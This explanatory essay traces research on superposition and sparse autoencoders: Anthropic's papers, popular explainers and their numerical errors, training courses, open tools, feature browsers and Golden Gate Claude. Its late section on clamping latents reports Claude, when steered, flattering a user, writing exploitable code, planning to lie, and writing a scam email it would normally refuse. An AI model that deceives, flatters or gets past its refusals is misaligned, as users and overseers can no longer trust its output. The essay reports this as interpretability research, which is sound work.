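Bricken and colleagues were least sure how much of the layer they had explained. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as removing the layer's output did, so they counted 79% of the layer's contribution as recovered. The autoencoder with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They warned that these percentages probably overstate how well the autoencoders work, because a model without its only neuron layer is a very low baseline. In informal tests, a new model trained with a much smaller neuron layer reached similar percentages.

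"Towards Monosemanticity" compared latents from two language models, trained on the same data from different random starts, to check that the latents weren't accidents of one training run. The median latent in the first model had a correlation of 0.72 with the most similar latent in the second. For neurons, the figure was 0.46. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and also found many interpretable latents. About 92% of their directions were spread over more than ten neurons. But more than half of the latents were almost never active, and nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, which Nanda couldn't interpret.

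These results are strong evidence that sparse autoencoders can find directions that are easier to understand than neurons and that affect a model's output. They don't determine how many features the model has, because larger autoencoders kept finding rarer latents and splitting existing ones into narrower versions. The team published an interactive browser of the latents along with the paper, so readers could examine an unselected sample.

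### What each team said it owed to the toy models

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge began their report with Anthropic's recent results on superposition, which they said motivated the search for a method to identify features. They worked outside Anthropic and wrote within three months of the toy-model paper, so their statement is good evidence that they took their problem from that paper.

Cunningham and colleagues took their explanation of polysemantic neurons from Elhage and colleagues, along with the hope of making models safe by listing every feature. They named the interim report as the direct motivation for their work. They also compared their method with Yun and colleagues' earlier dictionary learning on BERT, so they knew the method had other origins.

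Bricken and colleagues presented their paper as a continuation of the three routes. They called artificial data with known features "crucial to our early progress", because they could check an autoencoder's directions against those features. They credited Sharkey, Braun and Millidge with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic still considered them one option among several.

These acknowledgments concern the superposition hypothesis and the plan for solving superposition. None mentions the drawings of pentagons and triangles, so they can't show how much the illustrations mattered apart from the argument.

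It is also unclear how much the interim report influenced Anthropic. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, an October 2023 post by a member of Cunningham's team, describes both groups as following the report's lead but expresses doubt about how directly it inspired Anthropic. In a comment on the interim report, Tristan Hume, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, had written that Anthropic was already working on "very similar things", also with autoencoders. Sharkey later estimated that the interim report had brought progress forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

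## Videos, essays and podcasts that taught superposition

The teams that built the first sparse autoencoders worked from research papers, but other people could learn about superposition from videos, blogs and podcasts. Three well-known popular accounts came out between November 2023 and August 2024, after Anthropic had published its first sparse autoencoder results. They therefore can't be why researchers first took up the method, though they could have drawn more people to it. All three explained the basics of superposition correctly, but each got some important numbers or comparisons wrong.

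### A video for people reading the paper

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, recorded *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition* with Jess Smith. They read through the paper by Elhage and colleagues and discussed its main ideas, leaving the details for a possible second part. The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* describes Nanda's YouTube channel as reaching "a large audience", without giving a figure. One learner's notes, *Toy Models of Superposition, 2022*, recommend the walkthrough as "super helpful" to anyone with more time.

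Another viewer's notes, *Notes from the original paper*, record several points that the more popular accounts left out. Nanda stressed that reading features back with dot products doesn't reverse the compression, and discussed where a real transformer might be compressing its features. Nanda also said that even in layers described as having no special coordinate axes, the axes always matter a little, because a computer stores every coordinate as a separate number with limited precision.

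### Five concepts in two neurons

Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains superposition to readers with no background in the subject. Alexander labels the corners of the pentagon with everyday concepts, so that activations of 0.5 and 0 in two neurons mean "dog", and activations of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple".

This makes each concept a point, whereas in the toy model each feature is a direction from the center, and the arrows for active features add up. Alexander's warning that the network might read "dog" and "heart" together as "apple" makes sense only with arrows. If "apple" lies between the other two on a regular pentagon, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points at "apple". The dot product of this sum with "apple" is 0.62, but only 0.19 with "dog" or "heart", so the warning is correct.

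Alexander's essay is subtitled "Inside every AI is a bigger AI, trying to get out", an idea Elhage and colleagues had suggested as a hypothesis. Alexander went further, describing the pentagon network as an abstract five-neuron AI "doing all the cognition", although that network only copies its input.

Alexander also confused the language model with the autoencoder. One latent in Anthropic's 2023 study responded to "God" and made both "bless" and "-zilla" more likely as the next token. Alexander attributed this to the language model having too few neurons to keep God and Godzilla apart. He supported this with the example of a latent for "the" in mathematical text, which split into several narrower latents as the number of latents grew. In that experiment the language model stayed the same and only the autoencoder got bigger, so the example isn't evidence of what the language model could keep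 apart.

The essay gives GPT-4's size as "over 100 billion neurons", but notes that the real number was secret. It probably confuses neurons with parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, has 175 billion parameters but about 4.7 million neurons.

Alexander kept important caveats in his Astral Codex Ten essay. He passed on a friend's warning not to expect pentagons in GPT-4, explained that packing in more concepts creates more interference, and quoted Anthropic's concern that an autoencoder for a large model might cost more to train than the model itself. He ended by pointing interested readers to jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI and to training programs for alignment researchers, so the essay may have brought people into the field directly, though it is unclear how many.

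### Three hours with Dwarkesh Patel

Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's 2023 study, explained superposition in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that when data are high-dimensional and sparse, a model learns to pack in more features "than it has parameters".

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, not more than there are parameters. The pentagon network represents five features in two dimensions, but it has 15 parameters (ten weights and five biases). In this kind of toy model, every feature needs at least one weight of its own, so features can never outnumber parameters. GPT-3's activation vectors have 12,288 dimensions, so superposition requires just over 12,288 features, whereas Bricken's version would require more than 175 billion, its parameter count.

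Sholto Douglas, the other guest, suggested picturing two neurons as the axes of a plane, with different things represented in different parts of it. Like Alexander's pentagon, this picture doesn't show arrows being added. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, a listener compared superposition to phonetics, where a few distinctive features identify each speech sound. Ten yes-or-no properties can tell 1,024 sounds apart, but only if the sounds occur one at a time. A network using superposition must be able to read several features from the same vector.

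Bricken was more open than the other popularizers about what could be wrong with the whole approach. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bricken called the definition of a feature "tautological" and said that larger autoencoders keep finding narrower features and may eventually just fit noise. Bricken also thought it plausible that some representations form a continuous surface with no separate features to list. Asked what would count against the approach, Bricken said it would be finding that the features merely cluster the data, or that activating them strongly doesn't change the model's output as expected. Bricken admitted to being less sympathetic to other hypotheses after working on superposition for years.

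### How a network might store a fact

Grant Sanderson makes mathematics videos under the name 3Blue1Brown. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the text version of one of these videos, explains how a layer of neurons could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Sanderson and Sun assume that "Michael", "Jordan" and "basketball" each have a direction, and that these directions are nearly perpendicular. One neuron detects the full name by computing ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1). When the neuron is active, its output weights add the basketball direction to the activation vector, and could also add directions for the Chicago Bulls or the number 23.

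After working through the example, Sanderson and Sun point out that individual neurons very rarely represent one clean feature like this and introduce superposition as a possible reason. They describe sparse autoencoders as a tool for finding the features and link to Anthropic's posts.

Their argument for superposition is about capacity. A space with m dimensions can fit only m perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with m. They suggest this might explain why language models improve so much with size.

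### Why high-dimensional spaces have so much room

Sanderson and Sun base this claim on the *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*. By this lemma, any n points can be mapped into a space with roughly (log n)/ε² dimensions while changing the distances between them by at most a fraction ε. Nearly perpendicular directions come from applying the lemma to the origin and the tips of n perpendicular arrows of length 1 in n dimensions. The arrows' lengths and the distances between their tips barely change, so the angles stay close to 90 degrees. The dimensions needed grow only with the logarithm of n, so the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

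The blog Longest path search gives a direct proof in *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*. Make each vector by choosing m random signs and dividing by √m, so that its length is 1. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of m random signs, which is typically about 1/√m. That is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.009 in 12,288 dimensions, where a typical pair is only half a degree from a right angle. The probability that a given pair has an overlap above ε is at most exp(−mε²/2). With n vectors there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so if n is no larger than

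exp(mε²/4)

there must be some choice of signs for which no pair exceeds ε. The same formula holds if you also rule out overlaps below −ε.

The proof depends on allowing small positive overlaps. Longest path search points out that at most 2m vectors can have overlaps that are all zero or negative. The opposite pairs in the toy models reach this limit. With more vectors, some interference has to be positive, so a ReLU alone can't remove all of it.

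### The 3Blue1Brown simulation

In the video, Sanderson demonstrated the claim with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions. A program nudged the vectors closer to perpendicular, and the final plot seemed to show every pair between 89 and 91 degrees apart.

The Welch bound rules this out. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, at least one pair must have an overlap of

√((10,000 − 100) / (100 × 9,999)) ≈ 0.0995

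or more in size, which puts it at least 5.7 degrees away from a right angle. The problem isn't limited to one unlucky pair. Shi and colleagues give a related bound on the sum of all the squared overlaps, which implies that the average squared overlap here is at least 0.0099. For random vectors it is 0.01, so the starting vectors were already almost as spread out as possible by this measure.

The lesson now explains that the program had a bug. It barely penalized pairs with overlaps near 1 or −1, and these pairs were hidden at the far edges of the plot. If all the others really were between 89 and 91 degrees, there must have been at least 480,000 of these hidden pairs, nearly 1% of the 50 million total, though Sanderson and Sun call them "a few pairs". The program could have produced such a plot by grouping the vectors into 100 bundles of 100 nearly parallel vectors, with the bundles perpendicular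 to one another.

### Nick Yoder's correction

Nick Yoder, a viewer, wrote to Sanderson with better estimates, and the lesson now lists them:

- The range from 89 to 91 degrees is so narrow that nothing interesting happens below about 250,000 dimensions.
- At 85 degrees, where the overlap is 0.087, the number of vectors grows very quickly with dimension.
- At 85 degrees, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions have room for well over 40 billion vectors, and probably more than 10^17.
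- At 85 degrees, 116,000 dimensions have room for more than 10^100.

Sanderson accepted the correction but kept the broader point about exponential growth, and called the question of when the effect becomes noticeable interesting. The text lesson now defines "nearly perpendicular" as 85 to 95 degrees. Japanese notes on the video, titled *Superposition*, record the original wording as 89 to 91 degrees.

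Yoder also published an essay on the subject in 2025, *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*. According to a summary, *Mathematical Foundations of High-Dimensional Concept Representation in Language Models*, the essay describes Yoder's work with Sanderson on the problem. The essay received 286 points and 94 comments on the forum Hacker News within 11 hours. One commenter objected that it contained basic inconsistencies and ignored research on spherical codes, the mathematics of spreading points over a sphere.

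The random-sign proof provides an independent check on Yoder's numbers. At 85 degrees in 12,288 dimensions, it guarantees exp(mε²/4), or about 14 billion, vectors. Adding vectors one at a time and rejecting any that come too close to an earlier one roughly squares that guarantee, to about 10^20, so Yoder's 10^17 is plausible. At 89 degrees, the first method guarantees more vectors than dimensions only above roughly 160,000 dimensions, and the second only above roughly 80,000. Yoder's threshold of 250,000 is therefore somewhat high for random vectors, and it isn't a hard limit, because arrangements based on error-correcting codes can fit more vectors than random ones.

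Sanderson's general claim therefore still holds, although the demonstration failed. The forum post *how much superposition is there* similarly estimates that 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions would interfere less than 100,000 concepts would in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

### Room for directions and room for readable features

The capacity argument is about pairs of directions, but a language model has to read features from a sum of many directions. If 50 features are active and each adds a false signal of 0.087 to the reading of one other feature, the false signals total 4.35, more than four times the signal of a real feature at strength 1.

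Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", so that a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat linear representation and linear accessibility as separate claims. In their setup, each feature has one direction for writing it into the activation vector and another for reading it back with a dot product. They ask how many dimensions are needed to keep every reading within ε of the correct value, for any combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1.

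One way to guarantee this is to keep all the overlaps below ε/k, so that k false signals can't add up to more than ε. With overlaps that small, the random construction needs about

m = 4k² ln n / ε²

dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that no other choice of directions can do much better, because m must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(n/k). To see why, suppose the layer is narrower than that. Any large group of features must then contain a pair in which the reader for one responds to the other by more than ε/k. There are so many such pairs that at least one reader responds this strongly to 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so if those k features are active together, the error is larger than ε.

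The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Sanderson and Sun claimed, as long as the number of active features, k, stays fixed. But doubling k requires almost four times as many dimensions. Compressed sensing, which doesn't require a linear reader, only needs the number of dimensions to grow like k log(n/k). According to Garg and colleagues, adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear reader doesn't help much.

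Their result covers the worst possible combination of features. In a typical combination, some of the false signals are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that if the directions are random and have nothing to do with which features are active, a linear reader usually succeeds with a number of dimensions proportional to k log n. The difference is large for a billion features and a maximum error of ½:

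| Active features (k) | Dimensions for every combination | Dimensions for a given combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,300 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 133,000 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 3.3 million | 21,000 |

The middle column uses the random construction, and the right-hand column uses Vompa's formula without noise. By the same formulas, a space the size of GPT-3's could hold a billion features with 6 active at once in the worst case, or 59 in a typical one. Nobody can turn Yoder's billions of directions into a count of usable features without knowing how many features a real model has active at once. A trained model's directions also aren't random. Features that often appear together may have directions that overlap much more than Vompa assumes, which can make those features easier or harder to read.

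Features can be readable without having nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), an overlap of 0.6. The readout vectors (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" recover both features exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues show that features can all have nearly parallel directions and still be readable, even when there are many more features than dimensions. This requires the readout vectors and feature directions to be long. If they all have length close to 1, the feature directions must be nearly perpendicular.

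These limits also apply to the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder. Vompa notes that transformers can do the slower, step-by-step decoding that can recover more densely packed features. A language model could therefore store and use features that a standard sparse autoencoder can't recover.

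## Courses, problem lists and open tools for newcomers

Someone who had learned about superposition from a video or blog post still needed to learn how to run experiments, find a question small enough to answer and, ideally, find a supervisor. Between 2022 and 2025, a small number of people made all of this easier. Neel Nanda wrote many of the guides for newcomers. When he appeared on the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2023, he was producing resources for new interpretability researchers and was about to join Google DeepMind.

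### A glossary and a list of problems

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* collected the field's jargon in one place, with the stated aim of reducing what Olah and Carter call "research debt". The glossary made papers easier to read but didn't offer newcomers projects to work on.

Nanda wrote *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts that began in December 2022. Each problem has a difficulty grade. Nanda guessed that a beginner with some preparation could finish a grade A problem in a few days to two weeks. Grade B meant at least several weeks, grade C could fill an internship of two or three months, and grade D was only a rough idea. Jay Bailey, a volunteer, made a spreadsheet where people could sign up for a problem and find collaborators.

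The post on superposition, *200 COP in MI*, lists 45 problems, 20 of which involve building or changing a toy model. One of the easiest is to retrain the 2022 network with on/off features. A much harder one is to look for opposite pairs or other toy-model shapes in a real language model. The list led newcomers to superposition but not, at first, to sparse autoencoders, since none of the 45 problems calls for one. Nanda does ask in the introduction whether researchers could identify every direction that corresponds to a feature.

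Nanda also warned that toy models were harder for beginners than they looked. Several such projects had failed because the toy model left out an important part of the real problem. Nanda's first attempt put the ReLU on the compressed layer, where it does not help, instead of on the output.

*Card View for COP*, a database version of the list, has 339 problems, about 13% of them on superposition. Some people took up these problems, including one who signed up for five of the toy-model problems within three weeks in April and May 2023. Sign-ups were voluntary, so they don't show how many people used the list.

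In July 2024, Nanda added a note that the series was out of date, partly because it didn't discuss sparse autoencoders. *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, a reading list from the same year, called them one of the most promising tools in the field. Nanda recommended learning the technique from a coding tutorial rather than from papers, and named three parts, one on the toy model and two on sparse autoencoders.

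### The ARENA exercises

*Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* came from ARENA, a London training program for people who want to do technical AI safety work. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, also published the exercises free online. The tutorial's first version had seven sets of exercises. Three covered the main ideas of the toy-model paper, two extended them, and the last two introduced sparse autoencoders.

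Learners rebuild the network from "Toy Models of Superposition", train it at different levels of sparsity and plot the feature directions. They then try correlated features and a version with neurons. Next they train a sparse autoencoder on the compressed vectors, without giving it the directions, and check whether it finds all five features.

At first, the autoencoder may not recover all five directions, because some latents go dead. Small changes to a dead latent's weights don't affect the loss, so ordinary training can't revive it. If the features form a regular pentagon with arrows of length 1, and four latents each match one feature, the decoder can rebuild the fifth at strength 1 only by using the latents on either side of it at about 1.62 each, a total of 3.24. A latent with the right direction would need a value of only 1, so using one would improve accuracy and lower the sparsity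 penalty. In the exercise, learners reset the dead latents during training, and the autoencoder then recovers all five directions.

This demonstration is persuasive because learners can see the right answer on the plot. It is also an easy test, since the data fit the method's assumptions exactly. In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had trained autoencoders on the same toy model and found the model "too toy to be an interesting proxy for language models".

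McDougall greatly expanded the material in October 2024. The new version of *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders* opens with a short, optional part on the toy model. In the longest part, learners load autoencoders trained by others, rebuild the displays that researchers use to interpret a latent, and search for latents involved in a task like the "Alice and Bob" one that Cunningham and colleagues used. In later parts, they trace connections between latents and train new autoencoders on four models, including one that plays Othello. The notebooks run in a browser and come with solutions, so anyone who finishes them has working code for each step of a small study.

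### Mentors with a research question

ARENA graduates often went on to mentoring programs. The best known is MATS, which ARENA (2025) mentions first among the places its alumni have gone. Newcomers in MATS work full-time for several months with an experienced researcher and usually write a paper. Nanda, who mentors in the program, writes in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) that people completely new to the field often publish at a top conference within a few months.

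Three of the eight papers on sparse autoencoders in the 2024 reading list came from Nanda's MATS group. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and colleagues studied *transcoders*, a variant that predicts a neuron layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single vector. Connor Kissane, Rob Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied autoencoders to attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and colleagues looked for better ways to evaluate autoencoders.

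An earlier project in the same group, led by Wes Gurnee, used probes to study superposition. It found a neuron specific to French, and found that compound words such as "social security" were spread over many polysemantic neurons. The group moved to sparse autoencoders when the field did. Mentors also strongly influence what newcomers work on, so these papers reflect Nanda's interests as well as the newcomers'.

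### Libraries and trained autoencoders

Most of these projects involve reading a model's activations, changing them and running the model again. Nanda's library TransformerLens made this quick for GPT-style models. It also gave users 12 small language models with one to four layers, so they could start with something simpler than GPT-2. A second library, SAELens, loads trained autoencoders for use with these models and can train new ones. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, often let people take a first look without writing code.

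Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in mid-2024, also removed the need to train the autoencoders. It contains more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million latents in total. They cover all 26 layers of a language model with 2 billion parameters, all 42 layers of one with 9 billion, and a few layers of one with 27 billion. Many of the latents probably overlap, so the total isn't a count of features.

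Computing power had never been the main obstacle to studying small models, as Cunningham and colleagues' short training runs had shown. Gemma Scope was more useful for studying a larger model or comparing many layers, which would otherwise have required dozens of training runs.

### The cost of a first project

Participants in ARENA's January 2026 course spent one week on interpretability and estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 3.2 weeks. The next group, in June, estimated 2.4 weeks. Nanda allowed a few days to two weeks for a grade A problem, so learning the material and then working on one such problem would take roughly two to three weeks for someone on the course and three to five for someone studying alone.

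These figures are for people who already programmed well and in most cases had just spent a week revising the basics of neural networks. They also depend on the existing exercises and libraries. Without these, a newcomer would have had to write code to save activations, train an autoencoder and display the results. That would probably turn a grade A problem on Nanda's scale into a grade B or C one, taking several weeks to three months. By this estimate, the tools saved a beginner a few weeks to a couple of months, mostly of programming.

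### Whether the materials caused the turn

By 2024 the field was clearly moving toward sparse autoencoders. In April, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were scaling them up and studying how they work. A few months later, Nanda noted that all the papers on the method in the reading list had come out within the past year. Rigg, who went through the titles of about 4,000 submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, used "sae" as one of ten search terms. The abbreviation was evidently familiar by then, though this doesn't show how many submissions used the method. In January 2025, a review by Sharkey and colleagues, with about 30 authors from 18 organizations, called dictionary learning the most popular approach of its kind.

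All of this describes the whole field, including many experienced researchers. The best evidence about newcomers is that three of the eight papers came from MATS, but Nanda chose the eight and openly favored work from people he had mentored.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the popularity of sparse autoencoders to Nanda's charisma and the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". This is one researcher's impression, and Garriga-Alonso says he wasn't following the excitement when it peaked in 2024.

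The order of events also makes it unlikely that the materials started the turn to sparse autoencoders. The problem list left the method out, and several forum users were already testing it by July 2023, before Anthropic's paper and the courses that taught it. Nanda and McDougall added the method after it had produced results. The materials probably then brought in more people, since a beginner in 2024 could find a tutorial, working code, trained autoencoders and a mentor for this method.

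Courses seem to influence what people want to do. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's mid-2026 course, 18 said their career goals had changed at least partly during it. But there was no comparison group, and by then the course covered much more than sparse autoencoders. Applications are a poor measure of interest in sparse autoencoders, because they kept rising after excitement about the method had faded. ARENA received about 280 applications for its September 2025 course, 370 for January 2026 and 571 for May 2026.

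### The advice changes

In the September 2025 version of the guide for new researchers, Nanda wrote that the field was at the tail end of a "fad of incremental sparse autoencoder research". He used "fad" to mean a line of work that is popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into many limits and is then abandoned. Newcomers are especially at risk because they learn from papers written during the fad. Nanda included some of his own papers in the criticism and said sparse autoencoders had not changed the field as much as he had hoped.

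Nanda's criticism covered only small changes to the design and projects motivated solely by trying sparse autoencoders on something new. He still listed using sparse autoencoders among four essential techniques, along with probes, but told beginners they didn't need to know how to train one. He particularly recommended them for exploring a strange behavior when you don't know what you're looking for. In an interview that year with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes".

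*New ARENA material*, from February 2026, announced eight sets of exercises, and only one, on attribution graphs, built directly on sparse autoencoders. The others included linear probes, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), and experiments on models that behave badly. McDougall split the old autoencoder material into one set about individual latents and another about connections between them. By August 2026, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), the toy models of superposition had moved to the end of the interpretability chapter, so a beginner could finish the main autoencoder exercises long before reaching them.

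Other courses treat the method similarly. Bau Lab's *Week 0*, the outline of a university course on interpretability research, lists sparse autoencoders alongside steering, circuits and probes. A course by MAIA, a student group at MIT, puts *Toy Models of Superposition* under further reading, below papers on probes and on auditing models for hidden goals. One participant in ARENA's mid-2026 course asked whether the course should spend less time on interpretability overall, although more participants chose the interpretability week as their favorite than any other.

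### The same tools in critical work

The guides and tools also helped people find the method's weaknesses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues compared autoencoder latents with directions they had found using labels, on a task where they largely knew which features to expect. In the 2024 reading list, Nanda praised this study and wrote that sparse autoencoders should be able to beat existing methods "in a fair fight" on at least some real tasks. He also told readers that they probably didn't need a sparse autoencoder for steering.

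The team that released Gemma Scope later ran such comparisons itself. It announced that it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders and was moving to probes, and Garriga-Alonso considers that announcement the turning point in the field's opinion. Nanda, who led the team, also co-wrote the 2025 sparse-probing study, which used Gemma Scope's autoencoders. Open tools made it practical to test the method across many layers and tasks, and the people who had promoted it were among the first to report that it fell short. But because many studies use this shared suite, a flaw in how DeepMind trained the autoencoders could appear in all their results and be mistaken for a flaw in the method.

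## Feature browsers and Golden Gate Claude

Neuronpedia gave newcomers a *feature browser*, a website with a page for each latent of a sparse autoencoder. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a version of its model Claude with one latent turned up. Anthropic's interpretability team had already made scaling up sparse autoencoders a major priority after its October 2023 paper, so the demonstration did not start the turn to them. But it gave people outside the field something to try, and it looked like proof that the method worked.

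### What a feature browser shows

A page for a latent usually has four parts:

- The top examples are the passages on which the latent was most active, with colors marking its strength on each token.
- A histogram shows how often the latent takes each value above zero, and therefore how typical the top examples are.
- The output effects are the next tokens that the latent's direction makes more or less likely.
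- The label is a short description, usually written by a language model that has read some of the examples.

For every latent in 90 autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues published the examples that activate it most strongly and its effects on the model's output. They also published a page listing every latent active on each token of 25 passages, and a map of 4,608 latents that places similar ones near each other. Neuronpedia hosts similar pages for autoencoders from many research groups, including those in the Gemma Scope collection.

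The top examples and histogram show when a latent is active, but not what it does. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a latent could respond consistently to something and still have no function in the model.

### Patterns in random directions

People easily find a theme in ten sentences, so top examples are less informative than they look. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied single coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those with the highest values on coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. For the same coordinate, the top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

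To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether these were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a single coordinate | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
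| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Random directions did as well as BERT's own coordinates, so a clear theme in a direction's top examples is almost no evidence that the direction is special. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster farthest out in a given direction differs between datasets. They recommend checking an interpretation on several datasets.

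This experiment did not involve sparse autoencoders, whose latents are zero on most inputs and may behave differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that their latents were easier to describe than random directions, at least in early layers. The warning about datasets still applies to the browser for Claude. Although Claude is made for conversation, Templeton and colleagues took the browser's text examples from two public collections that contain no conversations between Claude and its users.

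Top examples also leave out weak activations, which often have a different meaning. One latent in Claude responds most strongly to bridges, tunnels, trains and other transport infrastructure, but it also responds weakly to mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference. The model may use low values for loosely related ideas or for uncertainty, the autoencoder may have separated the features badly, or the description may be slightly wrong. They worry less about the weakest activations because strong ones affect the model's behavior most.

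### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether the method would work on a commercial model. Bricken and colleagues had studied a language model with one layer. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to customers. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three autoencoders:

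| Latents | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest autoencoder had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, so up to 35% of the variance was missing from what the browser could show.

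One latent in the largest autoencoder responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all its strongest activations are on mentions of the bridge, while its weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To check whether the latent reliably detects the bridge, Templeton and colleagues tested it on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. It had the highest average activation of any latent in every language.

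They chose this latent because it was easy to interpret. For a fairer sample, they took 100 latents and 100 neurons at random, had Claude 3 Opus describe each one, and tested how well the descriptions predicted further activations. The latents scored significantly higher on average. Bricken and colleagues had found that this type of test could give high scores even to a model with shuffled weights, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears. But the researchers also inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons themselves, and again found the latents much clearer.

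The list of latents was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. From this pattern, they estimated that finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents, more than 80 times as many as they had. They thought finding every feature in every layer with their current methods would require much more computing power than training Claude itself.

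Templeton and colleagues also listed deeper problems. They had no true list of features to compare with, so they optimized a mixture of accuracy and sparsity that only approximated their goal. The sparsity penalty made the latent values too small. They also suspected that many features are spread over several layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer would capture them only partly.

### Latents for lies, flattery and dangerous code

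Because the hope behind this work was to make AI safer, latents related to dangerous behavior received special attention. Templeton and colleagues found latents for security flaws in code, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, biological weapons and scam emails, among others. They then tested many of them by *clamping*, which means holding a latent at a chosen value while the model runs:

- With the flattery latent at five times its highest observed value, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".
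- With the latent for insecure code at five times its highest value, Claude wrote a program with a memory error that an attacker might exploit.
- With the secrecy latent at five times its highest value, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.
- With the scam latent clamped, Claude wrote a scam email that its training would normally have made it refuse to write.

In another test, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, though this kind of model can't do that. When a latent for inner conflict was clamped at twice its highest value, Claude revealed the word and admitted that it couldn't forget it. A latent for openness and honesty also led it to answer truthfully.

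The names researchers give latents can sound more alarming than the evidence behind them. One is called "treacherous turns", a term in AI safety for a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to betray people. Its published examples include a company breaking its promises after a takeover, a website adding advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor going back on a deal. They suggest a general concept of betrayal, which any model trained on human writing would need.

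Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". To detect deception with a latent, researchers would need to know that it is active when the model deceives someone and inactive when the model merely discusses deception, which the clamping experiments don't test.

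### How Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude

Clamping works by splitting the activation vector x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the part it failed to reconstruct. The researchers change one latent in the reconstruction and then add the missing part back unchanged. If the latent has the value f and direction d, and they clamp it at c, the new vector is

x + (c − f)d

The rest of the model then continues from this vector, and the same thing happens at every token. Suppose a latent's highest observed value is 5 and you clamp it at ten times that, or 50. You add 50 times the latent's direction on a token where it is inactive, and 45 times on a token that already activates it fully. Text unrelated to the bridge is therefore steered toward it at least as strongly as text about the bridge.

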